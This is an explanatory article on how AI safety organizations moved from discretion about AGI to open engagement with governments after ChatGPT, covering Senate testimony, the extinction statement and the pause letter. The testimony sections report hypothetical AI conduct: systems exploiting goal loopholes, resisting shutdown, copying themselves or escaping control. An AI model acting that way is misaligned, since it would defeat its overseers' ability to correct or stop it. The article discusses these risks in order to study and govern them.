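# Why AI safety organizations began to engage openly with governments and security officials after ChatGPT

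## The earlier reticence about AGI and what changed in late 2022

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AI safety is the study of how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. For years, many people in the field were wary of telling governments how strategically important AGI might be, because they feared that a state that took the idea seriously would try to build AGI before its rivals did. This informal discretion norm weakened soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a year, researchers and company executives had testified to the US Senate about catastrophic risks, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, joined a new team inside the British government and briefed officials.

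AGI timelines are estimates of when somebody will build AGI, and they "shorten" when the expected date moves closer. Extinction risk is the risk that advanced AI causes the death of all humans, through misuse or through loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The difference between misuse and loss of control matters a good deal to people who work in national security. Misuse suggests an enemy with a weapon, a familiar problem with familiar remedies. Loss of control would threaten the country that built the system as much as anyone else, so building it first would not protect that country.

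### Two hazards and a causal chain

The vocabulary for the older worry comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately excluded false information, so withholding a claim as hazardous does not imply doubt about it. Some hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others lie in a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, from which a capable developer can work out the details. An attention hazard can exist even when the data and the idea are both already in print. An adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, and anyone who points to the most potent one shortens the search.

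A safety researcher could tell a defense official two kinds of dangerous things. One is a technical recipe for a more capable AI system, which is dangerous because anyone who can follow it gains something, though an official with no engineers can do little with it. The other is the claim that "this technology will decide who holds power", which contains no engineering. Thousands of students could hear that claim without consequence, but it is dangerous to tell an official who has a budget and a professional duty to worry about rivals.

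This is why people who held to the norm did not think an idea was safe to discuss just because it was already public. Bostrom argued that discussing a public idea can do further harm by raising its salience, meaning how much attention an audience pays to it. But he also saw risks in secrecy, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, and clumsy suppression often backfires. His example was *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The paper catalogues the harms of information without weighing them against the benefits, so it does not establish what AI safety organizations should have said to governments.

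The worry was that if officials heard that AGI was decisive, their states would invest in it, partly in case other states were doing the same. The extra money, computing power and talent would bring AGI sooner. Caution would then decline, because there would be less time for safety research and because any competitor that stopped to test its system would lose ground to the others.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worried that people who were warned about AI would grasp how powerful it could be but not how dangerous. Before ChatGPT, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021) distinguished a "caution" frame, in which the main danger is building advanced AI too fast, from a "competition" frame, in which the main question is who builds it and controls what follows. He feared that people would overrate the second. In January 2023,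 *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) described how a warning could have this effect. Someone who wants to convey that AI could be both powerful and dangerous has to begin with "powerful", which is easier to grasp. In his account, the listener accepts that part, misses the danger, and tries to make sure that the right country builds AI first. He was especially worried about people in and around government, above all in national security, and wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant instances. He gave no specifics, so outsiders cannot check how closely those instances fit his description.

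Older thinking about weapons gives some support to the later steps. Bostrom considered a country that leads in military technology and wants to extend its lead. If secrecy can keep it only about one generation ahead of its rivals, faster research may leave the gap unchanged and give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate lead. An essay in Time argued that describing AI as an arms race strengthens the belief that one has to race, when the parties could instead talk, make commitments and check that others keep them.

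But official interest does not automatically lead to investment. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics despite their apparent value. They include nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. These examples support the point, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that governments regard as decisive in a contest with rivals. Most of her cases are civilian, and officials did not generally believe that the first country to clone a person would dominate the rest.

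### How well documented the norm is

The most direct evidence that people held back AGI strategy work for this reason is secondhand. In 2019 a participant in an online forum for AI safety researchers reported, citing a source, that a fair amount of discussion about AGI strategy and governance was not public. Some of it was slow to reach publishable form, and some stayed private because the people writing it worried about information hazards and the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people each decide alone whether to release something, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

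The same participant later read a small but apparently representative sample of these documents and was troubled by them. The governance papers assumed that a reasonable investment in safety would produce an AGI that was both safe and competitive, and that the main danger was that developers would invest too little. By then, technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough and that the world would have to slow or stop AGI development. Privacy probably made such a gap harder to find and close. Not everyone in the thread accepted the case for privacy, and one reply pointed out that the hazardous ideas were becoming public anyway, over a period of years.

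Other evidence of this reticence is weaker than it first appears. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimated that his November 2023 review of the field, *Advanced AI governance*, captured at best about 70 percent of the relevant work. Maas (2023) noted that a significant portion of the key work was unpublished but gave no reason, and some of it may have been unfinished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, announced a policy of nondisclosure by default in late 2018, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. The policy covered MIRI's own research, so it shows a habit of secrecy in the field but not what anyone told governments.

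Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on talking about slowing AI down, which is a narrower subject than briefing officials. She had heard several reasons for the silence, including that restraint would hand the lead to less careful countries and companies, that ignorant regulators would regulate badly, and that campaigning for delay would betray friends who worked on AI capabilities. She also warned that she saw the field through a "one-person window" and that things might be different in Washington. The discussion that followed her essay supports this warning. One researcher recalled that even suggesting they rely on outsiders' judgment had felt like breaking a taboo. Another long-standing member of the same community replied that people had proposed coordinating with outsiders all the time, and that the real question was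 whether the outsiders would then do anything sensible.

Safety organizations also had other reasons to stay away from governments, which an observer could easily mistake for discretion. One was pessimism. A later forum post, *Our current big stupid*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was still very pessimistic in early 2023 about whether policy efforts would achieve anything. Such pessimism could explain why someone never asked to brief officials, even without any concern about information hazards. Another reason was embarrassment. Bostrom had described how serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots, for fear of being taken for crackpots themselves, and before 2022 human extinction by AI was such a topic in most ministries.

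Informal norms leave few documents, and people seldom record the meetings they chose not to request. The surviving evidence is a few forum threads and recollections, most of them from one English-speaking community centered in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some written after the norm had already weakened. At least one person who changed sides after ChatGPT attributed the earlier silence to fear of government investment and shorter timelines, so the norm was not simply invented in hindsight. No one knows how many people followed it or how often it was their deciding reason.

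### What counts as open engagement

Open engagement means telling governments, on the record or under one's own organization's name, that advanced AI may be a catastrophic or strategic danger. People often confuse it with private advice. A researcher who tells an official over dinner that AGI could arrive within a decade, and asks not to be quoted, is giving private advice, because nobody can hold an organization to the claim. An organization that sends staff to a confidential briefing under its own name is still engaging openly with the officials there, even if the public never learns what they said.

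Academic publication is also separate from direct engagement with governments. Officials could buy Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* from 2014, but a witness at a hearing has chosen to address officials. For someone worried about attention hazards, that choice of audience is the main difference between publishing and testifying.

Public campaigning usually aims at voters, journalists or fellow researchers, and reaches governments only through them, if at all. Well before ChatGPT, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, drew about 8,000 signatures. According to the forum question *What attempts have been made at global coordination around AI safety?*, its signatories agreed only to address AI safety sooner rather than later. They had not agreed on a policy for any government to adopt. Some public campaigns also address governments directly,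 as the institute did in its pause letter of March 2023, which appealed to both AI laboratories and governments.

Some people with AI safety concerns had worked with security agencies for years by then. Jason Matheny, who published on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, later directed IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In 2019 he became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, launched with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. CSET's analysts wrote openly, under their own names, for policymakers about computer chips, technical talent and Chinese research. They rarely presented this work as being about AGI, so CSET could advise security officials on AI without making the claim that the discretion norm discouraged. One exception,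 cited by Maas, was a July 2022 CSET report by William Hannas and colleagues about monitoring China's paths to "general" artificial intelligence. It came out four months before ChatGPT, and a rival's progress toward AGI was close to the last thing the norm's adherents would have wanted officials to read about.

Individuals also turned to outreach at different times. One commenter on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* had shifted from technical work toward outreach during 2022, expecting a flood of interest. One reason was a guess that AI systems would soon do well enough on a standard knowledge test to make Google fear for its search business. The other was a party where well-connected guests were already growing anxious about AI.

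Karnofsky, on the other hand, was still hesitant after ChatGPT. In February 2023 he said he was nervous about most ways in which governments might get involved, partly because they find it hard to drop rules that no longer make sense. *How major governments can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) advised them to avoid premature action, including any push to make AI more capable, while building up expertise and funding safety research. His main concrete suggestion, though, was that governments gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. He reasoned that this would reveal any real danger and prevent paranoid racing if there was none.

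### From ChatGPT to the end of 2023

ChatGPT's success set off a commercial contest in which Microsoft, Google and the AI company Anthropic brought out rival products, and people's estimates of when AGI would arrive moved closer. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the serious involvement of governments in AI safety to the same year. The main events came in this order:

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
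- December 22, 2022: Grace publishes her case for considering a slowdown.
- March 22, 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- April 24, 2023: The British government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it later renames the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- May 16, 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
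- July 25, 2023: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testifies before the same subcommittee with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.
- October 30, 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 1–2, 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both sign a joint declaration. Britain turns its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announces one of its own.
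- December 8–9, 2023: European Union negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act, with added duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

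## Public testimony that described advanced AI as a security threat

Between March and September 2023, five witnesses submitted six written statements to US Senate committees warning that advanced AI could endanger national security or humanity as a whole. Some of the statements mentioned AGI and others did not. Witnesses usually also read out a shorter version and answer questions, but the written statement is a better guide to what they chose to tell the government, because senators choose the questions.

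Three of the statements came from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Jason Matheny, RAND's president and a former IARPA director who had set up CSET, submitted *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on March 8, two weeks before the pause letter. He submitted *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) to an Armed Services subcommittee on April 19. His colleague Jeff Alstott, who had worked at IARPA and the White House, submitted *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) to a Homeland Security subcommittee on September 19.

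The other three witnesses appeared together on July 25, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Sam Altman in May. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) is mostly about people misusing AI. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) and *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) focus more on loss of control.

| Written statement | Dangers | AGI or human-level AI | Date for the danger | Main measures |
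|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, March 8 | Cyber weapons, disinformation, biological weapons | No | None | Tracking of AI hardware, more intelligence on foreign AI, biodefense, possible regulation |
| Matheny, April 19 | Automated cyber weapons, theft of models, military AI in China and Russia | No | None | Chip export controls, reports on large training runs, customer checks |
| Amodei, July 25 | Misuse, above all in biology; later, loss of control | Not by name | Two to three years for misuse | Secure supply chain, compulsory safety tests, money for measurement |
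| Bengio, July 25 | Misuse, accidents, loss of control | Yes | A few years to two decades for human-level AI | Licenses, audits, a treaty, laboratories for countermeasures |
| Russell, July 25 | Present harms; loss of control, up to extinction | Yes, throughout | None of his own | New agency, licensing, removal of unsafe systems from the market |
| Alstott, September 19 | Pandemics, cyber and nuclear weapons | One passing phrase | None | Independent assessment of the largest models, security rules, screening of DNA orders |

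### Threats the committees already knew

Matheny told the Homeland Security Committee that the country was unprepared for the weapons and disinformation that AI could help people produce. He also explained why the technology was especially hard for security agencies to handle. Private companies develop it, mostly outside the government's security arrangements, and employ most of the people who can assess it. It advances faster than agencies can reorganize. Intelligence analysts also struggle to tell malicious use from harmless use because they have few of the signs they normally rely on.

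A senator who had never heard of AGI could accept all of this, but the remedies were less conventional, especially in April. Matheny asked the Defense Department to make companies report large AI projects, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defense. His examples of what should trigger a report were a cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips, a training run (the long computation that produces a model) of more than 10^27 bit operations, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. He also wanted research into controls built into chips to prevent anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards. Because rules like these apply to any large model, whatever its developer wants it for, they would appeal to someone afraid of AGI as much as to someone worried about hackers.

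Alstott went further, stating that existing AI models could already help nonstate actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He also said that without safeguards, the barriers to such attacks would keep falling until one person could kill millions. He cited no study for the claim about existing models.

His main proposal was that independent assessors examine the largest models before training, during training and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. A model that failed could be held back. He suggested that the rules begin at 10^26 operations, which he said was several times more than any existing system had needed. He mentioned AGI only in a list, warning that AI could hasten the spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons and of "progressively more general intelligence". He did not explain why he grouped general intelligence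 with weapons.

### Amodei's case for the indirect approach

Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. He said bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. In two to three years, AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering that people could use them to cause large-scale destruction. Later, autonomous systems might become hard to control, and a sufficiently powerful one might threaten humanity.

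He conceded that this last category might sound like science fiction, but he called the risks "at least potentially real" and reminded the senators that he had signed a public statement about them. He explained that he would say little more because such risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to handle easily. He thought it might be best to approach them "indirectly", by practicing on nearer risks.

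Amodei began his case for two to three years with three growth rates. Each year, developers were training models on two to five times as many chips as the year before. The chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and the algorithms became about twice as efficient every year. Amodei multiplied the three to get a rough measure of an AI system's power, which on his figures grows about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. This measure describes what goes into an AI system, so Amodei still had to show that the extra power would turn into dangerous skill.

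He based this on a six-month study in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts examined whether AI systems could supply expertise that an attacker cannot get from textbooks or a search engine. He reported that the systems of 2023 could do so only "incompletely and unreliably", but that a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that, without safeguards, their successors would fill in all the missing pieces.

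Amodei deliberately kept his public account of the study general and offered senators a fuller briefing in private. Testimony on this subject can draw would-be attackers' attention to dangerous ideas, since they can read it too. Leaving out the detail made the testimony safer to publish, but it also prevented outsiders from checking the finding on which the forecast depended.

His proposals also addressed the long-term risks he had set aside. He wanted the law to require safety tests before the release of any new model, and he suggested that the tests also measure whether an autonomous system could escape control. He wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". A senator who cared only about bioweapons could vote for such rules, which would also cover loss of control.

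A week earlier, on July 18, another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, had brought a similar message to the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. He spoke about misuse and the unpredictability of AI systems, and he urged governments to develop ways of testing them instead of leaving that to the companies. The Council's permanent members include the United States, China and Russia, which made it one of the most sensitive audiences for people who worried about attention hazards.

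### Testimony that named human-level AI

Bengio wrote about "human-level AI", meaning systems that perform about as well as humans or better on most cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual sense of AGI. He had once expected it to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought a few years to a couple of decades was plausible. He reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, agreed. He worried most about the short end of that range, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably not be ready if human-level AI arrived within five years.

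Bengio explained loss of control by comparing the goals people give AI systems to contracts. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose, and an AI system can do the same with a goal. A system might also resist being switched off if it concluded that this would prevent it from reaching its goal. He argued that people tend to close loopholes only after something has exploited them, and that they might get very few chances to do so with a system more capable than humans.

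He asked for licenses, independent audits, criminal penalties, a worldwide treaty and a UN agency modeled on the one for nuclear energy. He also wanted secure laboratories in several countries to develop defenses against rogue AI, under multilateral oversight so that the work would not start an arms race. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, he told the senators that no country should do this work alone, because a democracy with power over a superhuman AI might stop being a democracy. He also said, without showing how he had calculated it, that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100.

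Russell used the term AGI throughout to mean machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. He gave no date of his own, but he quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would not be surprised by something like AGI within a decade, and he put Hinton's estimate at 5 to 20 years. Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach AGI. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing and that nobody could say when they would come.

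He argued that this uncertainty was a reason to act early. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Russell wanted a new agency with the power to make rules and a requirement that every provider have a working way to shut down its systems. He most favored the mandatory recall of any system that broke certain rules, such as by copying itself or breaking into other computers. He told the senators that no government could match private spending on AI, but that a company that might lose its product would have a strong reason to find out how it worked.

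Russell's testimony included some of what people who followed the discretion norm had not wanted officials to hear. He estimated the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more and described it as a magnet pulling the whole field forward. The kind of listener Karnofsky had worried about would probably remember that number and forget the danger. But Russell also gave the senators a reason to be calmer about China. He had visited the month before and thought people had slightly overstated the threat from its AI developers, who had mostly built weaker copies of American systems.

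The senators sometimes conflated the witnesses' forecasts. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and he immediately turned to viruses and toxic chemicals. Amodei's forecast of two to three years had been about misuse. He replied that the risks from truly autonomous models were further off, though perhaps not much further, and Bengio repeated that superhuman AI might take a couple of decades.

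Accounts of the hearing also varied. Bloomberg, in *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), reported Amodei's warning that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence, a claim he had not made in his written statement. The Washington Times (2023) distinguished the long-term existential risk he described from the nearer danger of bioweapons. The Center for AI Policy, in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), praised the senators and witnesses for a substantive discussion of existential risk. Amodei had chosen to focus on the nearer danger, but he could not limit the hearing to it with Bengio and Russell testifying beside him.

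When Senator Josh Hawley took up Amodei's supply-chain proposal, the conversation turned to a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan and to separating American supply chains from China, neither of which Amodei had raised in writing. Amodei said he did not know much about restrictions on Chinese components, but he agreed that the United States had to build chip factories faster.

### A security hearing without AGI

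The Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing on AI and national security on the same day that Alstott testified. In Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), the witnesses addressed much the same worries as Alstott about cyberattacks, disinformation and China but came to very different conclusions. Neither LeCun nor the military scholar Benjamin Jensen mentioned AGI or human extinction in his opening statement.

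Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Marine Corps University, mainly feared that the United States would use AI badly. He warned that intelligence analysts without training in statistics would be unable to explain why they disagreed with a model. In a future crisis, an adversary could feed false data to American systems until they misidentified a school bus as a missile launcher. After one such mistake, commanders might stop trusting a system that was nearly always right. He asked for better training, more flexible institutions and better data, which would help agencies adopt more AI. His statement did not call for limits on AI development.

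LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, wanted the United States to share its AI more freely. He accepted that some models should stay closed, but argued that the industry should be built on an openly available basic model, because open work would improve faster and keep the country ahead of its adversaries. Alstott was meanwhile telling another group of senators that once somebody publishes a complete model online, its spread "essentially cannot be stopped". Amodei and Bengio had made a similar argument in July, although Amodei thought that the open models released up to then carried fairly limited risks. Both sides appealed to American leadership, so that goal alone gave senators little basis for choosing between them.

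Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned a premise behind much of the worry about a race, arguing that policymakers pay too much attention to which country makes the next breakthrough. He said general-purpose technologies like electricity and AI bring power to the country that spreads them best through its whole economy, and he thought China was weak at this. By his count, China had 29 universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, against 159 in the United States.

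If Ding is right, there is much less to gain from being first. But his analogy to electricity would be weaker if AGI could itself do the slow work of adapting a new technology to every business, which electricity could not do. That possibility is a large part of why people in AI safety thought AGI was different.

### Open engagement or continued discretion

All six statements count as open engagement. RAND attaches a notice to its testimonies saying that the opinions are the author's alone, but Matheny was RAND's president, so few senators would have thought he was speaking only for himself.

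Yet Matheny's two statements are also compatible with the discretion norm, which concerned AGI and not AI in general. A witness can discuss AI openly while staying discreet about AGI in the same statement. CSET's analysts had mostly worked that way before ChatGPT.

It is harder to say whether Matheny was holding something back. He had earlier worked on human extinction, and his remedies suggest a wider concern. The threats he listed in March were close to those that Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's chair, listed in September. But none of that committee's three witnesses opened by asking for controls on the training of large models. RAND's witnesses and Amodei did ask for controls on the largest systems, as people worried about AGI would.

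A simpler explanation is that committees invite witnesses to speak about the committee's own area of responsibility, so a short statement to people who oversee cyber defense will naturally be about cyber defense. Large models might deserve special rules merely because they are the best at writing malicious code. The written statements are consistent with either explanation.

Amodei's case is clearer because he gave his reason. He said he believed the risk to humanity might be real, but recommended working on nearer problems because Congress could do more about them. He expected senators to find the long-term risk too remote to act on, which is almost the reverse of the fear behind the discretion norm. It would therefore be misleading to call his testimony a continuation of the old reticence, even if both lead a witness to talk about bioweapons.

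The testimony also discussed rivalry between states, even though it left out the term "AGI". Matheny reminded both committees that China aimed to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Amodei wanted the United States to secure its supply chain partly "in order to maintain its lead". He thought this lead would give the country enough breathing room to impose strict standards on its own companies. Avoiding the term "AGI" could not stop officials from seeing AI as a contest, if that was the purpose of discretion.

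### What became of the two-to-three-year forecast

People can soon check warnings about a nearer threat, a drawback that talk of AGI mostly avoids. Amodei's window of two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026. When answering Hawley, he named 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and warned of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained AI systems by then.

He said there was a substantial risk that, if nobody put safeguards in place, AI systems would be able to supply all the missing expertise, and that this could greatly increase the number of people capable of a large-scale attack. He did not predict that an attack would happen, so the absence of one does not refute him. He also gave no probability for his forecast, so no single outcome could have clearly refuted it.

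The best direct test of the claim about inexperienced people is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They split 153 novices into two groups of nearly equal size and gave them a set of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the whole set, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet-only group.

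In the trial, AI did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, at least with the models of mid-2025, when the period Amodei had warned about was just beginning. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is still better evidence than was available in 2023. Russell had cited an exercise in which MIT students obtained alarming advice from chatbots within an hour, but that exercise could not show whether anyone could have acted on the advice.

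In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its finding about uplift concerns people who already have money and expertise. Amodei's main fear in 2023 was that AI would give such abilities to many people who lacked them. For those people, his forecast looks premature as of mid-2025, though the trial does not show what they could do with the models of 2026.

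## The extinction statement and the effect of speaking together

On May 30, 2023, two weeks after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence, 22-word statement. Its signers wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then, including Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton. Unlike a Senate witness, the signers did not have to explain their concern or answer questions about it, and they proposed no policy, but they all publicly stated the same concern on the same day.

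### How the statement came about

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. In *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in April 2023, he asked why more experts were not speaking up about the danger (Krueger, 2023). He described a White House press conference where a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing.

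Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction by AI had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. In *Experts*, a report for the Associated Press, O'Brien (2023) recorded another reason Krueger gave for this reluctance, which was that scientists did not want to sound as if they thought AI was conscious or "doing something magic". Krueger argued, however, that a system does not need to be self-aware to be dangerous.

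Dan Hendrycks, who had founded CAIS after finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, organized the statement. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts. One was Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. The sentence then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

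Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues were privately worried. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. He kept it short to unite people who disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them. He thought a "menu" of 30 proposals would dilute the message.

A long list of proposals can lose many signatures even if each proposal is popular. Suppose 100 people accept the central claim, and each of 30 proposals is acceptable to 95 percent of them. If their objections are unrelated, only about 21 people will accept the whole list (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). In practice, someone who likes one proposal will often like the next, so the loss would be smaller, but each added proposal still gives somebody a reason to refuse.

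The signers came to include people from well outside computer science, such as Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, and former Pentagon officials who had worked on AI strategy and on nuclear, chemical and biological defense. AI professors from Chinese universities also signed. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called on both governments and the industry to confront the risk. The statement was not addressed to anyone in particular, so it was partly a public campaign and partly open engagement with governments.

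Holden Karnofsky signed too, although he had worried that officials who heard warnings about AI would learn that it was powerful but not that it was dangerous. The wording may have suited him because it mentioned extinction but not who would gain from building AI first. The comparison with nuclear war was less reassuring, since governments have also considered nuclear weapons worth having.

### Private opinions and public signatures

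Social scientists call the situation that Hendrycks described pluralistic ignorance. Each person thinks that few others share their view and therefore keeps quiet, and everyone else takes the silence as a sign that they are alone too.

Ten researchers at one laboratory might all worry about extinction while each assumes that the other nine do not. An anonymous survey could correct this mistake, but a researcher who reads the results alone cannot tell whether the boss has read them or assumes that the staff have, so raising the subject at a meeting still feels risky. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A list of famous names on the news comes close to creating common knowledge, because people who see it can assume that their colleagues have seen it too.

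The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was aiming for this effect with its *Statement on AI Risk*. In the preamble, CAIS wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Unlike a survey percentage, a list of names lets a nervous doctoral student point to a particular professor who agrees, and the professor cannot easily deny it.

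Even people who know that others agree with them may not want to go first. Granovetter (1978) explained this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* with the example of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person will. At that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. One drawback is the risk of arrest, which falls for each rioter as the crowd grows. A worried researcher might instead risk ridicule or a damaged career, and speaking with others reduces those risks too.

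Granovetter used a crowd of 100, but ten researchers are enough to show how the model works. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and they sign a public statement one after another. The researcher with a threshold of 0 signs without waiting for anyone. The researcher with a threshold of 1 then sees one signature and signs too. Two signatures are enough for the researcher with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

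If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the researcher whose threshold is 1, one person signs and nobody follows, because everybody else is waiting for at least two signatures. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of signers falls from ten to one.

Both results follow from the rule r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the number of people who have signed by round t, and F(r(t)) is the number of people whose threshold is no higher than r(t). The process stops when F(r(t)) = r(t), because no one new signs in the next round.

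| Signatures so far | Signatures next round, original group | Signatures next round, changed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

The changed group stops at one signature, but it would reach ten if it got past that point. An organizer can help by collecting names privately and promising to publish nothing until all ten have signed. Each researcher then has to choose between staying silent and appearing in public beside nine others. Even the most cautious researcher is willing to sign with nine others, so all ten can sign, no matter whom the organizer asks first.

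A smaller list of three names would also work: the researcher with a threshold of 0 and the two with a threshold of 2. Each of those two would appear beside two other people, as they require, and the remaining seven would then join one at a time.

This works only if people trust the organizer. Early signers must believe that the list will not leak and will not be published with only a few names. Roose does not mention CAIS promising a minimum number of signatures. But approaching prominent researchers first could have served much the same purpose, because people give some signatures more weight than others. A laboratory employee probably found Hinton's name more reassuring than the names of ten strangers.

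Colleagues' names can matter even more. When CAIS was slow to add new signatures after the launch, one supporter complained that academics needed to know who at their own institution had signed, since few would ever work with Hinton. Organizers also cannot use a private list to recruit people who simply disagree. Yann LeCun did not sign, and given his views, a longer list would probably not have persuaded him.

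The model may overstate how hard silence is to break. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the exact threshold with a probability, so that each person becomes more likely to act as participation rises, with even odds at the threshold. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found, because somebody occasionally acts early and closes a gap that would have stopped others from joining. It could even get a group to act when everyone was willing but nobody wanted to go first.

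By late May, Hinton had left Google, Altman had testified and more than 1,000 people had signed the pause letter, which makes it harder to say how much the joint CAIS list achieved. Some of its signatories might have spoken up within a few months anyway, but the heads of three competing laboratories would have been less likely to do so on the same day and in the same words.

Granovetter also warned against inferring what individuals think from what a group does. Researchers' earlier silence did not prove that they were unconcerned. The 350 signatures likewise did not show what most AI researchers believed, because the list does not record how many people saw the statement and declined to sign it.

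### What the pause letter asked for

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* added a program for governments that included outside audits, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies and legal liability for harm.

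The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, far more than the CAIS statement had at its launch. Bengio and Russell signed both. But few people at the leading laboratories signed the letter, and the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected because he wanted the pause to be indefinite. Despite their objections to the letter, Altman and Gates both signed the CAIS statement.

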